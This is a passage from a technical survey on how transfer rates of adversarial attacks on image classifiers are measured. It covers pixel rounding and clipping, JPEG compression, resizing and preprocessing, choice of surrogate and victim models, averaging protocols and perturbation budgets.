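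Undoing the normalization matters because networks take inputs in different units. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists three rules for converting a colour value i. One implementation of Inception-v3 uses i/255 − 0.5, another uses 2i/255 − 1, and the VGG and ResNet models in the Keras library subtract the training set's mean from i. An experimenter who wants a budget of 16/255 might enter 0.063. This gives the intended 16 levels under the first rule but only 8 under the second, because the range is twice as wide, so the attack looks weaker than it should. Under the third rule, 0.063 is a small fraction of one level, and rounding removes the perturbation.

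It is easy to forget to clip pixel values to 0–255. An attack that adds 16 to a value of 250 produces 266, which an 8-bit image can't store. If the victim model receives the unclipped array, the perturbation is stronger than any an attacker could submit, so the measured success rate is too high. Converting the array to 8 bits without clipping can be worse, because 266 may wrap around to 10, turning a nearly white value nearly black.

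Some attacks finish by truncating pixel values to whole levels, as Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) note in *Walking on the Edge*. Truncation turns a change of +6.4 into +6 but a change of −6.4 into −7, so it darkens the picture slightly. It can also let a tiny floating-point error push a value at the lower edge of the budget one level outside it. Rounding to the nearest level can exceed the budget too, if the budget is not a whole number of levels. For example, a budget of 0.05 is 12.75 levels, and a change of 12.75 rounds to 13.

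### When rounding matters

The usual attack takes ten steps of 1.6 levels each. Each step moves a colour value up or down by 1.6, unless the gradient is exactly zero or the value is clipped, so the final change depends only on the difference between the number of upward and downward steps. The table shows this change in levels, assuming the original image's colour values are whole numbers. The lower rows show the change for a budget of 2/255, also divided into ten equal steps.

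| Steps up minus steps down | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 16/255, before rounding | 0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 16 |
| Budget 16/255, after rounding | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Budget 2/255, before rounding | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Budget 2/255, after rounding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The largest rounding error is 0.4 of a level in both cases. This hardly matters at 16/255, but at 2/255 it erases the smallest changes. Zhao and colleagues say that attacks use the sign function partly to stay within the 8-bit range of values, but this works only if the step is a whole number of levels. TA-Bench's L∞ steps are exactly one level, so rounding has no effect if the original values are whole numbers.

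For a perturbation that spans many levels, the rounding error behaves like random noise between −0.5 and +0.5 of a level. Zhang and colleagues use this to predict the L2 norm D after rounding from the norm ρ before it:

E(D²) = ρ² + n · Δ² / 12

Here E is the expected value, n is the number of colour values and Δ is one level, or 1/255. For a 224 by 224 colour image the second term is about 0.19. A perturbation that uses the full 16/255 everywhere has a norm of about 24.3, and rounding adds only 0.004 to it. Rounding would push a perturbation at TA-Bench's L2 budget of 5 slightly over the limit, to about 5.02.

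The formula fails for very small perturbations because most values round back to their original values. On a 299 by 299 image, rounding is likely to erase an update with an L2 norm below 0.1 entirely, since a norm of 0.1 spread evenly would change each colour value by only about 0.05 of a level.

Minimal-distortion attacks often produce perturbations this small because they look for the smallest change that fools a model. Their images end up just across the decision boundary, and rounding can push them back. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* measured this effect by running public attack code and converting the results to whole numbers. The figures below are white-box success rates. FGSM was tested on a handwritten-digit network, and the other attacks on ImageNet models. The last three attacks search for small perturbations.

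| Attack | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| CW, L2 version | 100% | 10% |

The CW figure applies to one public implementation with default settings, not to the attack as originally evaluated. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced CW, measures success only after rounding. If rounding makes an attack fail, the method changes one pixel value at a time to restore it. The paper also notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels.

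An attack can also allow for rounding while it runs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their own method, boundary projection, on ImageNet with 100 gradient computations per image. Rounding once at the end gave an average L2 distortion of 1.43. Rounding after every step gave 0.32, because later steps could correct for its effects, and adjusting the step lengths as well gave 0.28. All three versions fooled the model on every image. Attacks without such corrections did worse. For example, an L2 version of PGD fooled the model within a distortion of 1 on 61% of images before rounding and on none after it.

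These experiments all tested the images on the model that produced them. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) also tested transfer in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, using networks that detect whether someone has shrunk an image or smoothed it with a median filter. They repeated all their experiments with rounding and report that it had little effect on transfer and mainly weakened the attack on the surrogate.

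They give no figures for the rounded runs, but their floating-point results suggest an explanation. The weaker I-FGSM setting changed pixels by at most about 0.3 of a level on average. It fooled the surrogate every time and the other networks at most 18% of the time. If the original pixels were whole numbers, rounding would restore most of these images exactly. The attack would then usually fail on the surrogate, but transfer could drop only slightly because it was already low. The stronger setting changed pixels by about 2.5 levels and transferred in up to 94% of cases, and a change of that size survives rounding. Perturbations large enough to transfer are therefore usually large enough to survive rounding. The large losses in the table above are weak evidence about transfer rates in the large benchmarks, which use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255.

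### PNG and JPEG

Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images in a standard format, "e.g., PNG or JPG", before measuring transfer. Unlike JPG, PNG is lossless. It preserves whole-number pixel values exactly, so saving and reloading an image as PNG tests only the effects of clipping and rounding.

JPEG compression discards information. The encoder separates brightness from colour, often halves the resolution of the colour channels, and divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It represents each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The step sizes are generally larger for fine patterns, and lowering the quality setting increases them all. A faint, fine-grained perturbation may not change any of the rounded strengths in a block, and the decoded block is then the same as for the clean image.

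Compression also makes the perturbation budget ambiguous, because heavy compression alone can change pixels near a sharp edge by more than 16 levels. Experimenters have to say whether the budget applies before or after compression. They also have to compress the clean images in the same way, or errors caused by poor image quality will count as successes for the attack.

Transfer tests that vary only the JPEG quality are hard to find. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) includes a victim that compresses its input as a defense. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and an L2 budget, MI-FGSM fooled this victim 12.8% of the time, and 15.8% when combined with TI, the attack based on shifted images. Both rates come from compressed images, so they indicate which attack copes better with compression but not how much transfer the compression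 removed. Measuring that would require saving the same adversarial images at several quality settings and testing them on the same victim.

### Images of the wrong size

Most ImageNet networks take 224-pixel images, so experimenters often shrink the 299-pixel competition images. Resizing before the attack doesn't affect the perturbation. But if the attacker computes the adversarial image at 299 pixels on Inception-v3 and the victim's software then shrinks it to 224, the resizing changes the perturbation too.

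Shrinking removes fine detail. A row of 299 pixels can hold at most 149 alternations between light and dark, and a row of 224 can hold 112, so about the finest quarter cannot survive as it was. Suppose the software shrinks the image by averaging, so that each new pixel covers about 1.33 old ones in each direction, and the perturbation has a budget of 16 levels:

- If the whole area changes by +16, the shrunken area also changes by +16.
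- If the change alternates between +16 and −16 along each row, with every row the same, no new pixel changes by more than about 8 levels. A pixel that covers equal parts of both signs does not change at all.
- If the signs form a checkerboard, no new pixel changes by more than about 4 levels.

Other interpolation methods give different results. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels, so it preserves the full change in those it keeps, but it drops about 44% of them. Some bilinear routines widen their averaging window when they shrink an image, while others always use only the two nearest pixels in each direction, which lets more fine detail through in distorted form. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels negative weights, so it can push a change above the budget. A paper that states only "resized to 224" therefore omits resizing details that can affect its rates.

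Image processing probably weakens some attacks more than others. DI randomly resizes the image while generating a perturbation, so its perturbations should survive a victim model's resizing better than those of plain I-FGSM.

Many convolutional networks accept images of several sizes, so a size mismatch can go unnoticed. Petrov and Hospedales tested Inception networks on 224-pixel images until a Keras update restricted those models to 299 pixels, and they note that reproducing their setup requires an older version of Keras. Zhao and colleagues resize original images to 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 for their other models, but do not process adversarial images. Read literally, this means that Inception-v3 receives adversarial images at 224 pixels instead of 299 when the surrogate is ResNet-50. Testing Inception-v3 on clean 224-pixel images would show whether some of its errors come from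 the image size.

### The TA-Bench experiment

Li and colleagues found that earlier researchers often fed adversarial images directly into the victim models, or only resized them to the victim's input size. TA-Bench uses each victim's official preprocessing. For a ResNet-50 victim, the adversarial image is resized to 256 by 256 with bilinear interpolation and then cropped to the central 224 by 224. If the image was originally 224 by 224, the network receives only its central 196 by 196 pixels, slightly enlarged. The crop removes about 23% of the image, along with the perturbation there.

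They compared the two practices using I-FGSM images computed on ResNet-50 with a budget of 8/255:

| How the victims received the images | Mean victim accuracy | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 86.16% | 13.84% |
| Through each victim's own preprocessing | 87.79% | 12.21% |

Preprocessing lowered the error by 1.63 percentage points, or about an eighth. With 5,000 images, that is roughly 80 fewer errors per victim. Their figure breaks the result down by victim for this one attack, surrogate and budget. They say other surrogates and attacks gave similar results, but they give no numbers.

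The one-eighth loss cannot be assumed to apply to every published rate, because I-FGSM is a weak attack at this budget and a stronger one could lose a larger or smaller share. The experiment also changed the resizing and cropping together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Errors on clean images may also account for some of the difference. If Li and colleagues used the official preprocessing to select images that all the models classified correctly, the victim models may have misclassified a few of those clean images without that preprocessing, and those errors would count as attack successes. Testing the clean images with and without the preprocessing would show whether this happened.

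### Normalization and clean controls

Normalization is the last step before the victim's first layer, and an error here usually raises the measured transfer rate. Petrov and Hospedales describe the Keras VGG models as taking colour channels in the order blue, green, red and subtracting 103.939, 116.779 and 123.68 from them respectively. These models will misclassify more images, both clean and adversarial, if they are given red, green, blue images or values scaled for an Inception network. An experimenter who selected the images with a correct pipeline and assumes that clean error is still zero will count all the extra errors as transfer.

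The remedy is to run the clean images through the same code as the adversarial ones. Their accuracy should match the figure from the selection step, or the model's published accuracy if there was no selection. This check also catches wrong sizes, unsuitable crops and damage from JPEG compression. It does not catch a mistake in the attack's units, such as a budget applied to normalized values. To find one, the experimenter has to measure the largest change in pixel levels between the original and the saved adversarial image.

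### Does preprocessing belong to the victim?

Li and colleagues treat resizing and cropping as part of the victim model. Zhao and colleagues leave adversarial images unprocessed because they classify input preprocessing as a type of defense. Some defenses consist entirely of such operations, but engineers ordinarily resize and crop images to improve accuracy or speed rather than to defend a model, and a model's published accuracy normally depends on this step.

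Feeding images directly to the target network isolates the two networks, which is useful for studying why their errors coincide. Using the target's official preprocessing is better for supporting claims about what an attacker could do to a working classifier, because the attacker cannot switch the preprocessing off. The experimenter may not know what preprocessing a commercial service uses.

The preprocessing results of Zhao and colleagues do not fill the gap left by the TA-Bench experiment. One of their defenses, R&P, randomly resizes and pads the input. PGD images computed on ResNet-50 succeed 98.2% of the time against R&P, but only 79.6% of the time against DenseNet-121, the most vulnerable of the undefended victims. The network behind R&P is therefore probably the surrogate itself, or something very close to it, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a different model.

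The attack ends when the adversarial image is saved as a PNG, and all later processing is part of the victim. The experimenter can reload the file, check that the perturbation is within budget, and run the image through the victim both with and without the official resize and crop. The second run adds one forward pass per image, which takes far less compute than the attack.

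## Choosing surrogate and victim models

Most papers report an attack's average result over a model panel, which is the set of surrogates and victims in the experiment. This average depends on the panel as much as on the attack. Li and colleagues compared two surrogates, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B, using SGM. This attack takes more of its gradient from skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. The table gives mean victim accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The first and last rows are published results, and the middle three are averages of the published per-victim figures.

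| Victims averaged | ResNet-50 surrogate | ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The nine models other than the surrogate | 31.97% | 28.80% |
| The eight models common to both averages | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| The four convolutional networks among the eight | 17.1% | 33.9% |
| The three vision transformers among the eight | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| 15 further models | 49.87% | 39.80% |

ResNet-50 is a much better surrogate than ViT-B against convolutional victims, and ViT-B is much better against transformers, so the overall winner depends on how many of each the panel contains. The first row is also slightly unfair to ResNet-50, because each surrogate is excluded from its own average. ResNet-50's average includes ViT-B, its hardest victim, while ViT-B's includes ResNet-50, which is only moderately hard for it. ViT-B's lead falls from 3.2 points to 1.3 on the eight shared victims. It is 10.1 points on the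 15 further models, eight of which are transformers.

### Families of victims

Models with related architectures, the same training data or similar training recipes tend to fail on the same adversarial images. If a panel contains several families of such models, its average transfer rate is

R = Σ (n_g / n) · r_g

where n is the number of victims, n_g is the number in family g, and r_g is the mean rate within that family. Adding another relative of an easy victim raises R even though the attack hasn't changed.

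Testing on many related victims also makes the average transfer rate look more reliable than it is. Suppose there are 20 victims in four families of five, and 80% of the variance in transfer rates lies between families. The usual formula for the effective size of a clustered sample, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), gives 4.8 with n = 20, m = 5 and ρ = 0.8. The 20 victims therefore provide about as much information as five unrelated ones for predicting the transfer rate on a new type of model.

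### Eighteen victims and three protocols

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on a deliberately mixed panel of 18 victims:

- four convolutional networks
- seven vision transformers
- four spiking networks, whose units send a pulse only when their accumulated input passes a threshold
- three dynamic networks, which first look at a shrunken copy of the image and examine selected regions only if they are still unsure

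Seven of the 18 victim models also served as surrogates. The test used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the surrogates classify correctly, and PGD ran for 40 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The transfer rates count only adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate.

With PGD and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the rate is 49.0% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network with skip connections, but 12.2% on Inception-v3 and 2.3% on ViT-B. Rates on the spiking networks range from 35% to 54%. Yu and colleagues suggest that spiking units are too sensitive to small input changes. Clean error may explain part of the result, since the images were selected without checking whether the spiking networks classified them correctly before the attack.

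Some of the 18 victims also share underlying architectures. The four spiking networks are conversions of only two convolutional architectures, each calibrated in two ways, and the dynamic networks use ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as building blocks. This affects the comparison between SGM and LinBP, an attack that skips some non-linear functions when it computes gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SGM does better on all seven transformers, while LinBP does better on the other three convolutional networks and all four spiking networks. Averaged over the 17 victims other than the surrogate, LinBP leads 42.4% to 39.5%. Without the spiking networks, SGM narrowly leads, 30.6% to 30.0%, so the attack with the higher average depends on whether those four networks are included.

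A victim's settings also affect how well attacks transfer. The dynamic networks stop processing an image once their confidence reaches a threshold, and most attacks transfer better as that threshold rises. Yu and colleagues report results at a threshold of zero, where most attacks do worst but TI does not, so TI's good results on these networks depend partly on that choice.

The study proposes three protocols for summarizing results across the whole panel of 18 models. Protocol 1 averages the outputs of all the models and counts the images that fool this ensemble. (The paper's introduction describes an average of logits, but a later passage describes an average of probabilities. The two can give different answers because a model with unusually large logits can dominate an average of logits.) Protocol 2 gives the average number of victims that an image fools. Protocol 3 counts an image only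 if it fools all 18.

These scores are for attacks computed on Inception-v3. ILA starts from an existing adversarial image and enlarges its effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers. IR penalizes interactions between parts of the perturbation, and VMI is MI-FGSM with variance tuning.

| Attack | Protocol 1: ensemble fooled | Protocol 2: victims fooled | Protocol 3: all 18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
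| PGD | 0.62% | 2.42 | 0.04% |
| TI | 1.80% | 3.60 | 0.08% |
| DI | 2.20% | 3.73 | 0.04% |
| ILA | 1.98% | 5.52 | 0.04% |
| IR | 2.52% | 3.59 | 0.12% |
| MI | 2.28% | 4.04 | 0.10% |
| NI | 2.38% | 4.01 | 0.10% |
| VMI, as printed | 3.38% | 0.06 | 1.40% |

ILA is clearly first on protocol 2, third from last on protocol 1, and tied for last on protocol 3. The VMI row must contain a mistake, because if 1.40% of images fooled all 18 victims, the average number of victims fooled per image would be at least 0.25. The intended order was probably 1.40%, 3.38 and 0.06%. In that case ILA is fourth from last on protocol 1, and its other positions don't change.

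An attack can do well on protocol 2 and badly on protocol 1. Suppose an image fools ten of the 18 models, but the other eight still give the true label a probability of 0.9. The true label's average probability across all 18 is then at least 0.4. To exceed that, the ten fooled models would have to give the same wrong label an average probability above 0.72. If they favour different labels or spread their probability over several, the image scores ten on protocol 2 and nothing on protocol 1. The study has no per-victim figures for ILA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, so this is only a possible explanation for the reversal there. ILA does not show the reversal with every surrogate. With DenseNet-121, it ranks seventh of nine attacks on all three protocols.

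Protocol 3 is very coarse for weak attacks. With 5,000 images, 0.04% is two images and 0.12% is six, so the differences in the last column mean little. The highest score in the study is 5.56%, or 278 images, for DI computed on ViT-B. Yu and colleagues take the low scores as confirmation that earlier work overestimated transferability. The poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers supports this, but the scores are also low partly because of how protocol 3 is defined. A score cannot exceed the rate on the hardest victim, and adding a victim can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

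### When the average includes the surrogate

Scores on protocol 2 count the surrogate as a victim. For PGD from ResNet-50, the 18 published fooling rates add up to 4.32 fooled models per image, or 3.32 without ResNet-50 itself. The published score is 4.22, which is close only to the first sum. About one of the fooled models per image is therefore the surrogate.

The same problem affects the "Average" column in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM's average success rate is 27.7% over 13 models, but these include ResNet-50 itself, where the rate is 99.6%. Recalculating the mean over the other 12 models gives 21.7%.

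Including the surrogate changes the average by (w − m) / n, where w is the white-box rate, m is the mean rate on the other models and n is the total number of models, counting the surrogate. For I-FGSM that is (99.6 − 21.7) / 13, or 6.0 points. When two attacks both have white-box rates near 100%, including the surrogate narrows the gap between them slightly but can't change their order. When their white-box rates differ, it can distort the comparison more. One-step FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of images, so excluding it lowers FGSM's average much less, from 30.3% to 28.7%, and FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 points to 7.0.

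The order of two attacks, SU and IDAA, reverses in the targeted results. SU optimizes the whole image together with a random crop of it, and IDAA mixes local regions of adversarial images.

| Targeted attack | Rate on ResNet-50 | Published average | Average without ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| IDAA | 34.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |

SU has the higher published average only because it always fools its own surrogate. On the other models, where the attack has to transfer, IDAA succeeds about twice as often. Including surrogates distorts the benchmark's average even more for ensemble attacks, because four of the 13 models are surrogates. The basic ensemble attack averages 66.8% over all 13 models but 52.2% over the nine that are not surrogates.

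### Averages over several surrogates

TA-Bench excludes the surrogate from each average. For a surrogate s, the average accuracy is

AA(s) = (1/9) · Σ acc(s, v), over the nine victims v other than s

where acc(s, v) is the accuracy of victim v on images computed on s. Li and colleagues then report the mean of AA(s) over all ten surrogates (AAA), the best value (BAA) and the worst (WAA). "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so the best value is the lowest accuracy.

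For the benchmark's heavy optimization back-end, AAA is 42.42%, BAA is 32.74% (from ViT-B), and WAA is 58.62% (from Inception-v3). Changing only the surrogate can therefore shift the result of the same attack by about 26 percentage points. AAA is the expected result for an attacker who picks one of the ten surrogates at random, and BAA is the result for an attacker who knows which one is best.

These summaries are comparable only if the attacks ran on the same surrogates. PNA, which ignores the gradient through a transformer's attention layers, has the lowest WAA in the benchmark at 31.50%, but it runs only on the four vision transformers. The plain back-end's worst result is 58.62% across all surrogates and 45.24% on those four, so PNA's advantage falls from about 27 points to about 14 when both are compared on the same models.

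### Tuning victims and held-out victims

Attacks have settings, such as which inner layer to use. If researchers choose the settings that work best on the victims in their results table, they also fit the attack to those victims' quirks, so the reported rate is higher than an attacker should expect on a new model. A pure transfer attacker couldn't tune this way, because it requires feedback from the victim.

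Li and colleagues tuned each attack on 500 images separate from the test images, using the nine models other than the surrogate as victims. Because the settings could still overfit to those nine models, the study also tests the attacks on 15 victims not used in the tuning: seven convolutional networks and eight vision transformers.

The table shows how much several additions to the heavy back-end reduce mean victim accuracy. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks models collected during that training. MoreBayesian fine-tunes the surrogate so that the attacker can sample many slightly different versions of it. ILA++ is a later variant of ILA. All gains are differences between published figures, in percentage points.

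| Addition | Surrogate | Gain on the 9 tuning victims | Gain on the 15 held-out victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoreBayesian | ResNet-50 | 8.61 | 5.25 |
| LGV | ResNet-50 | 3.88 | 1.59 |
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 2.51 |
| SGM | ViT-B | 3.94 | 2.33 |
| ILA++ | Mean of all ten | 0.92 | −0.31 |

Every gain shrinks, and the gain from ILA++ disappears. Tuning is probably not the only cause, because the held-out models are also harder to fool. The back-end's own AAA rises from 42.42% to 52.65% on them. To isolate the effect of tuning, an experimenter could split one panel into two similar halves, tune on each half in turn, and compare the results on the two halves each time.

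### Weight versions

"ResNet-50" is the name of an architecture that has several sets of trained weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a library of pretrained models, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. They recommend loading the newer weights with the option weights="DEFAULT", but don't report how much this changes transfer rates.

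Results from TA-Bench suggest that a surrogate's training can make a large difference. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. Under SE, an attack that treats a transformer's successive layers as an ensemble, mean victim accuracy is 35.93% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 24.70% with BEiT-B and 18.61% with DeiT-B.

Newer weights are a sensible choice, but "DEFAULT" is a poor way to report them because the weights it loads can change when the library is updated. A paper should give the full name of the weights and the library version for both surrogates and victims. Anyone who compares a new rate with an older one also needs to check that both were measured with the same weights.

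### Different training data and class balance

Most benchmarks assume that the surrogate and victim models share training data. An attacker without that data has to collect their own images, and the classes may occur in different proportions. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework for testing transferability under these conditions. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, and the framework's eight cases cover every combination of these three factors matching or differing between surrogate and victim.

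| Case | Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Victims per surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different | 3 |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same | 2 |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different | 6 |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same | 1 |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different | 3 |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same | 2 |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different | 6 |

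Most results in the ImageNet benchmarks belong to C3. In this study, C1 is the white-box case, where the surrogate is also the only victim, so averages across the eight cases should exclude it.

Alecci and colleagues ran experiments on three two-class tasks: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates and bad images by hand or with software, and kept 10,000 per set. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each set at four class ratios, from 50/50 to 20/80, for a total of 24 models per task. They then tested every model as surrogate against every model as victim, with seven attacks and 300 adversarial images per attack and surrogate.

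Architecture mattered most, and all the attacks did much better in the four cases where the surrogate and victim shared an architecture than in the four where they didn't. In the mismatched cases, simple edits such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square often beat a computed attack. Across all eight cases, they did so in 24% of comparisons for bikes and for cats and dogs, and in 30% for men and women. Such edits are an easy control for any panel on which transfer is weak.

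The paper describes the models as fine-tuned, which may partly explain why architecture dominated. If they started from public ImageNet weights, as is usual, two ResNet-18s fine-tuned on different data still began as the same network. A model that a company trained from scratch would be less similar to the attacker's surrogate than any victim in this test.

In the men and women task, when the victim had trained on 20% men and 80% women, TI almost always made it misclassify images of men, whatever ratio the surrogate had trained on. Making it misclassify images of women was very hard. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on four women for every man tends to predict "woman" when an image is ambiguous. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of classes among the attacked images, so an unbalanced task needs a separate rate for each class.

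The evidence on data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compare attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison can show that one dataset produces easier victims, but not how much the mismatch reduces transfer. The statistics are also confusing. The researchers write that the two distributions of success rates nearly coincide for cats and dogs and differ for men and women, yet the significant difference they report (p = 0.01) is for cats and dogs.

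The study filters images only by the surrogate, so the victim's clean error further complicates the results. A mismatch in data can both weaken the attack and raise that error. The paper's finding that harder tasks are more vulnerable has the same weakness, although the reported differences are probably too large for clean error to explain fully.

Two later papers reuse the framework. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models hardened by adversarial training, in more than 130,000 evaluations. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) keeps the class balance equal, which leaves only C1, C3, C5 and C7. For ImageNet panels, the original study is better evidence about which mismatches to test than about how large their effects are, since it covers only two-class tasks, which it describes as somewhat toy-like.

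### Reporting a panel

The most useful result a paper can publish is the rate for every surrogate and victim pair, with the surrogate's own result marked as white-box, because readers can then calculate any average they want. For a large panel, such as the 48 models in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, the rates can go in a data file.

In the main text, a mean for each family is more informative than one overall mean. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the published averages for MI-FGSM with and without TI differ by only half a point, but the two attacks have different strengths. The family means below exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate.

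| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 vision transformers | 5 defended models | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MI-FGSM with TI | 47.9% | 18.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% |

TI improves transfer to the defended models but reduces it to both undefended families. A paper that reports a single number can average the family means so that larger families don't count more.

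Grouping models into families takes judgment. Architecture is the obvious basis, but converted or modified versions of one network belong together, and shared pretraining can also justify grouping models. Researchers should fix the grouping before they see the results, and set aside some victims, preferably including a whole family, before they start tuning the attack. The success rates on those victims are the best estimate of how well the attack would work on a model its designers had never tried.

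## Perturbation budgets and distortion curves

Researchers give all attacks in a comparison the same norm budget so that none can score higher just by changing the image more. But attacks under the same L∞ budget can still differ widely in how much they change the image overall. The choice of budget also matters, because an attack that fools most victim models at 16/255 may fool few at 4/255.

### Equal limits, unequal perturbations

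*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks by root mean square error (RMSE), the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of colour values. With a budget of 16 levels, RMSE cannot exceed 16. The last column below converts the paper's approximate figures into L2 norms for a 224 by 224 image.

| Attack | RMSE, in levels | L2 norm |
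|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | about 10.7 |
| PGD with momentum (MI or NI) | about 12 | about 18.3 |
| FGSM | about 16 | about 24.3 |

The attacks usually take ten steps of 1.6 levels each. The RMSE would be about 5 if the steps went up and down at random, and 16 if they all went the same way. Momentum makes successive steps go the same way more often, so the attack uses more of its perturbation budget, which helps to explain the gap.

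To test whether perturbation size affects transfer, Chen and colleagues ran seven optimization rules on four surrogates and tested the resulting images on nine victim models. They stopped each attack when the surrogate's loss reached a set value. With one exception, the rules that produced larger perturbations also transferred better. Adding a loss term that rewarded distance from the original image increased transfer in every case. When they instead stopped each attack at an RMSE of 15, almost all the rules transferred about equally well.

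The last result compares the seven rules only where all of them use nearly the whole budget, because an RMSE of 15 corresponds to 88% of the largest possible mean squared change. The rules also differ only in how they use gradients, so the experiment leaves out attack families such as input transformation.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that perturbation size explains part of the difference in transferability between attacks. FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM there, as its larger perturbations would predict. But MI-FGSM transfers better than FGSM, by about 4 points on average when the surrogate is excluded, even though momentum attacks make smaller perturbations than FGSM. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting RMSE alongside the L∞ budget, which requires no extra attack runs.

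### Which budgets are customary

The usual budgets are 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. In the 2017 NIPS competition, Kurakin and colleagues drew the budget for each batch of 100 images at random from these three and 12/255, so scores averaged over four budgets.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift in perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, on the grounds that strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at 16/255. In its experiments, budgets above 4/255 also made adversarial images easier to detect. A detector's average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.86 at 4/255 and about 0.94 at both 8/255 and 16/255. The shift is not complete, since Wang and colleagues still used 16/255 in February 2026.

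White-box tests of defenses have their own budget conventions. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use reference budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A transfer rate at 16/255 is therefore not comparable to a white-box robustness figure at 4/255, even for the same ImageNet model.

### A rate is one point on a curve

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that transfer rates rise with the budget for every attack it tested. How fast they rise depends on the attack and the victim model, so two attacks can rank differently at different budgets. Yet *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

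The clearest examples of crossing curves come from white-box tests. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38 levels). Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking as the L2 budget varied.

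There are two ways to compute such a curve. Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, so the experimenter can run them once, sort the images by perturbation size and count how many fall below each budget. Attacks such as PGD take the budget as an input, so Dong, Fu and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image. For example, if an attack succeeds at 16 levels but fails at 8, they try 12 next. This search assumes that an attack which works at one budget also works at every larger one. That assumption can fail for transfer because the attack computes the perturbation without using the victim model.

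Their transfer results show that comparing attacks at a single budget can hide a difference between them. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-56 with images computed on TRADES. At 8/255, the two attacks looked similar, with accuracy at 72.9% under FGSM and 70.3% under BIM (another name for I-FGSM). But the median image needed a budget of about 17/255 to be misclassified with FGSM and 12.5/255 with BIM. Both attacks failed on most images at 8/255, so the comparison there depended on the minority that were easy to attack.

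*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. Transfer studies also need a point at a budget of zero, where the error rate is the clean error. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can happen without that point. The study ran seven attacks on medical images at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and found almost no relationship between success and perturbation size. For vision transformers, the correlation between success and L2 norm was 0.01. The six attacks that used a single surrogate all had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%.

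Curl and colleagues conclude that success rates are an inadequate measure on their own. A simpler explanation of their results is that the victim networks misclassified most of the images before the attack. The networks had been trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on the medical data, so there was no reason to expect their outputs to match the medical labels, and the study counted every misclassified image as a success. Running the unperturbed images through the same networks would show whether this explanation is correct.

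### The same attacks at 16/255 and 4/255

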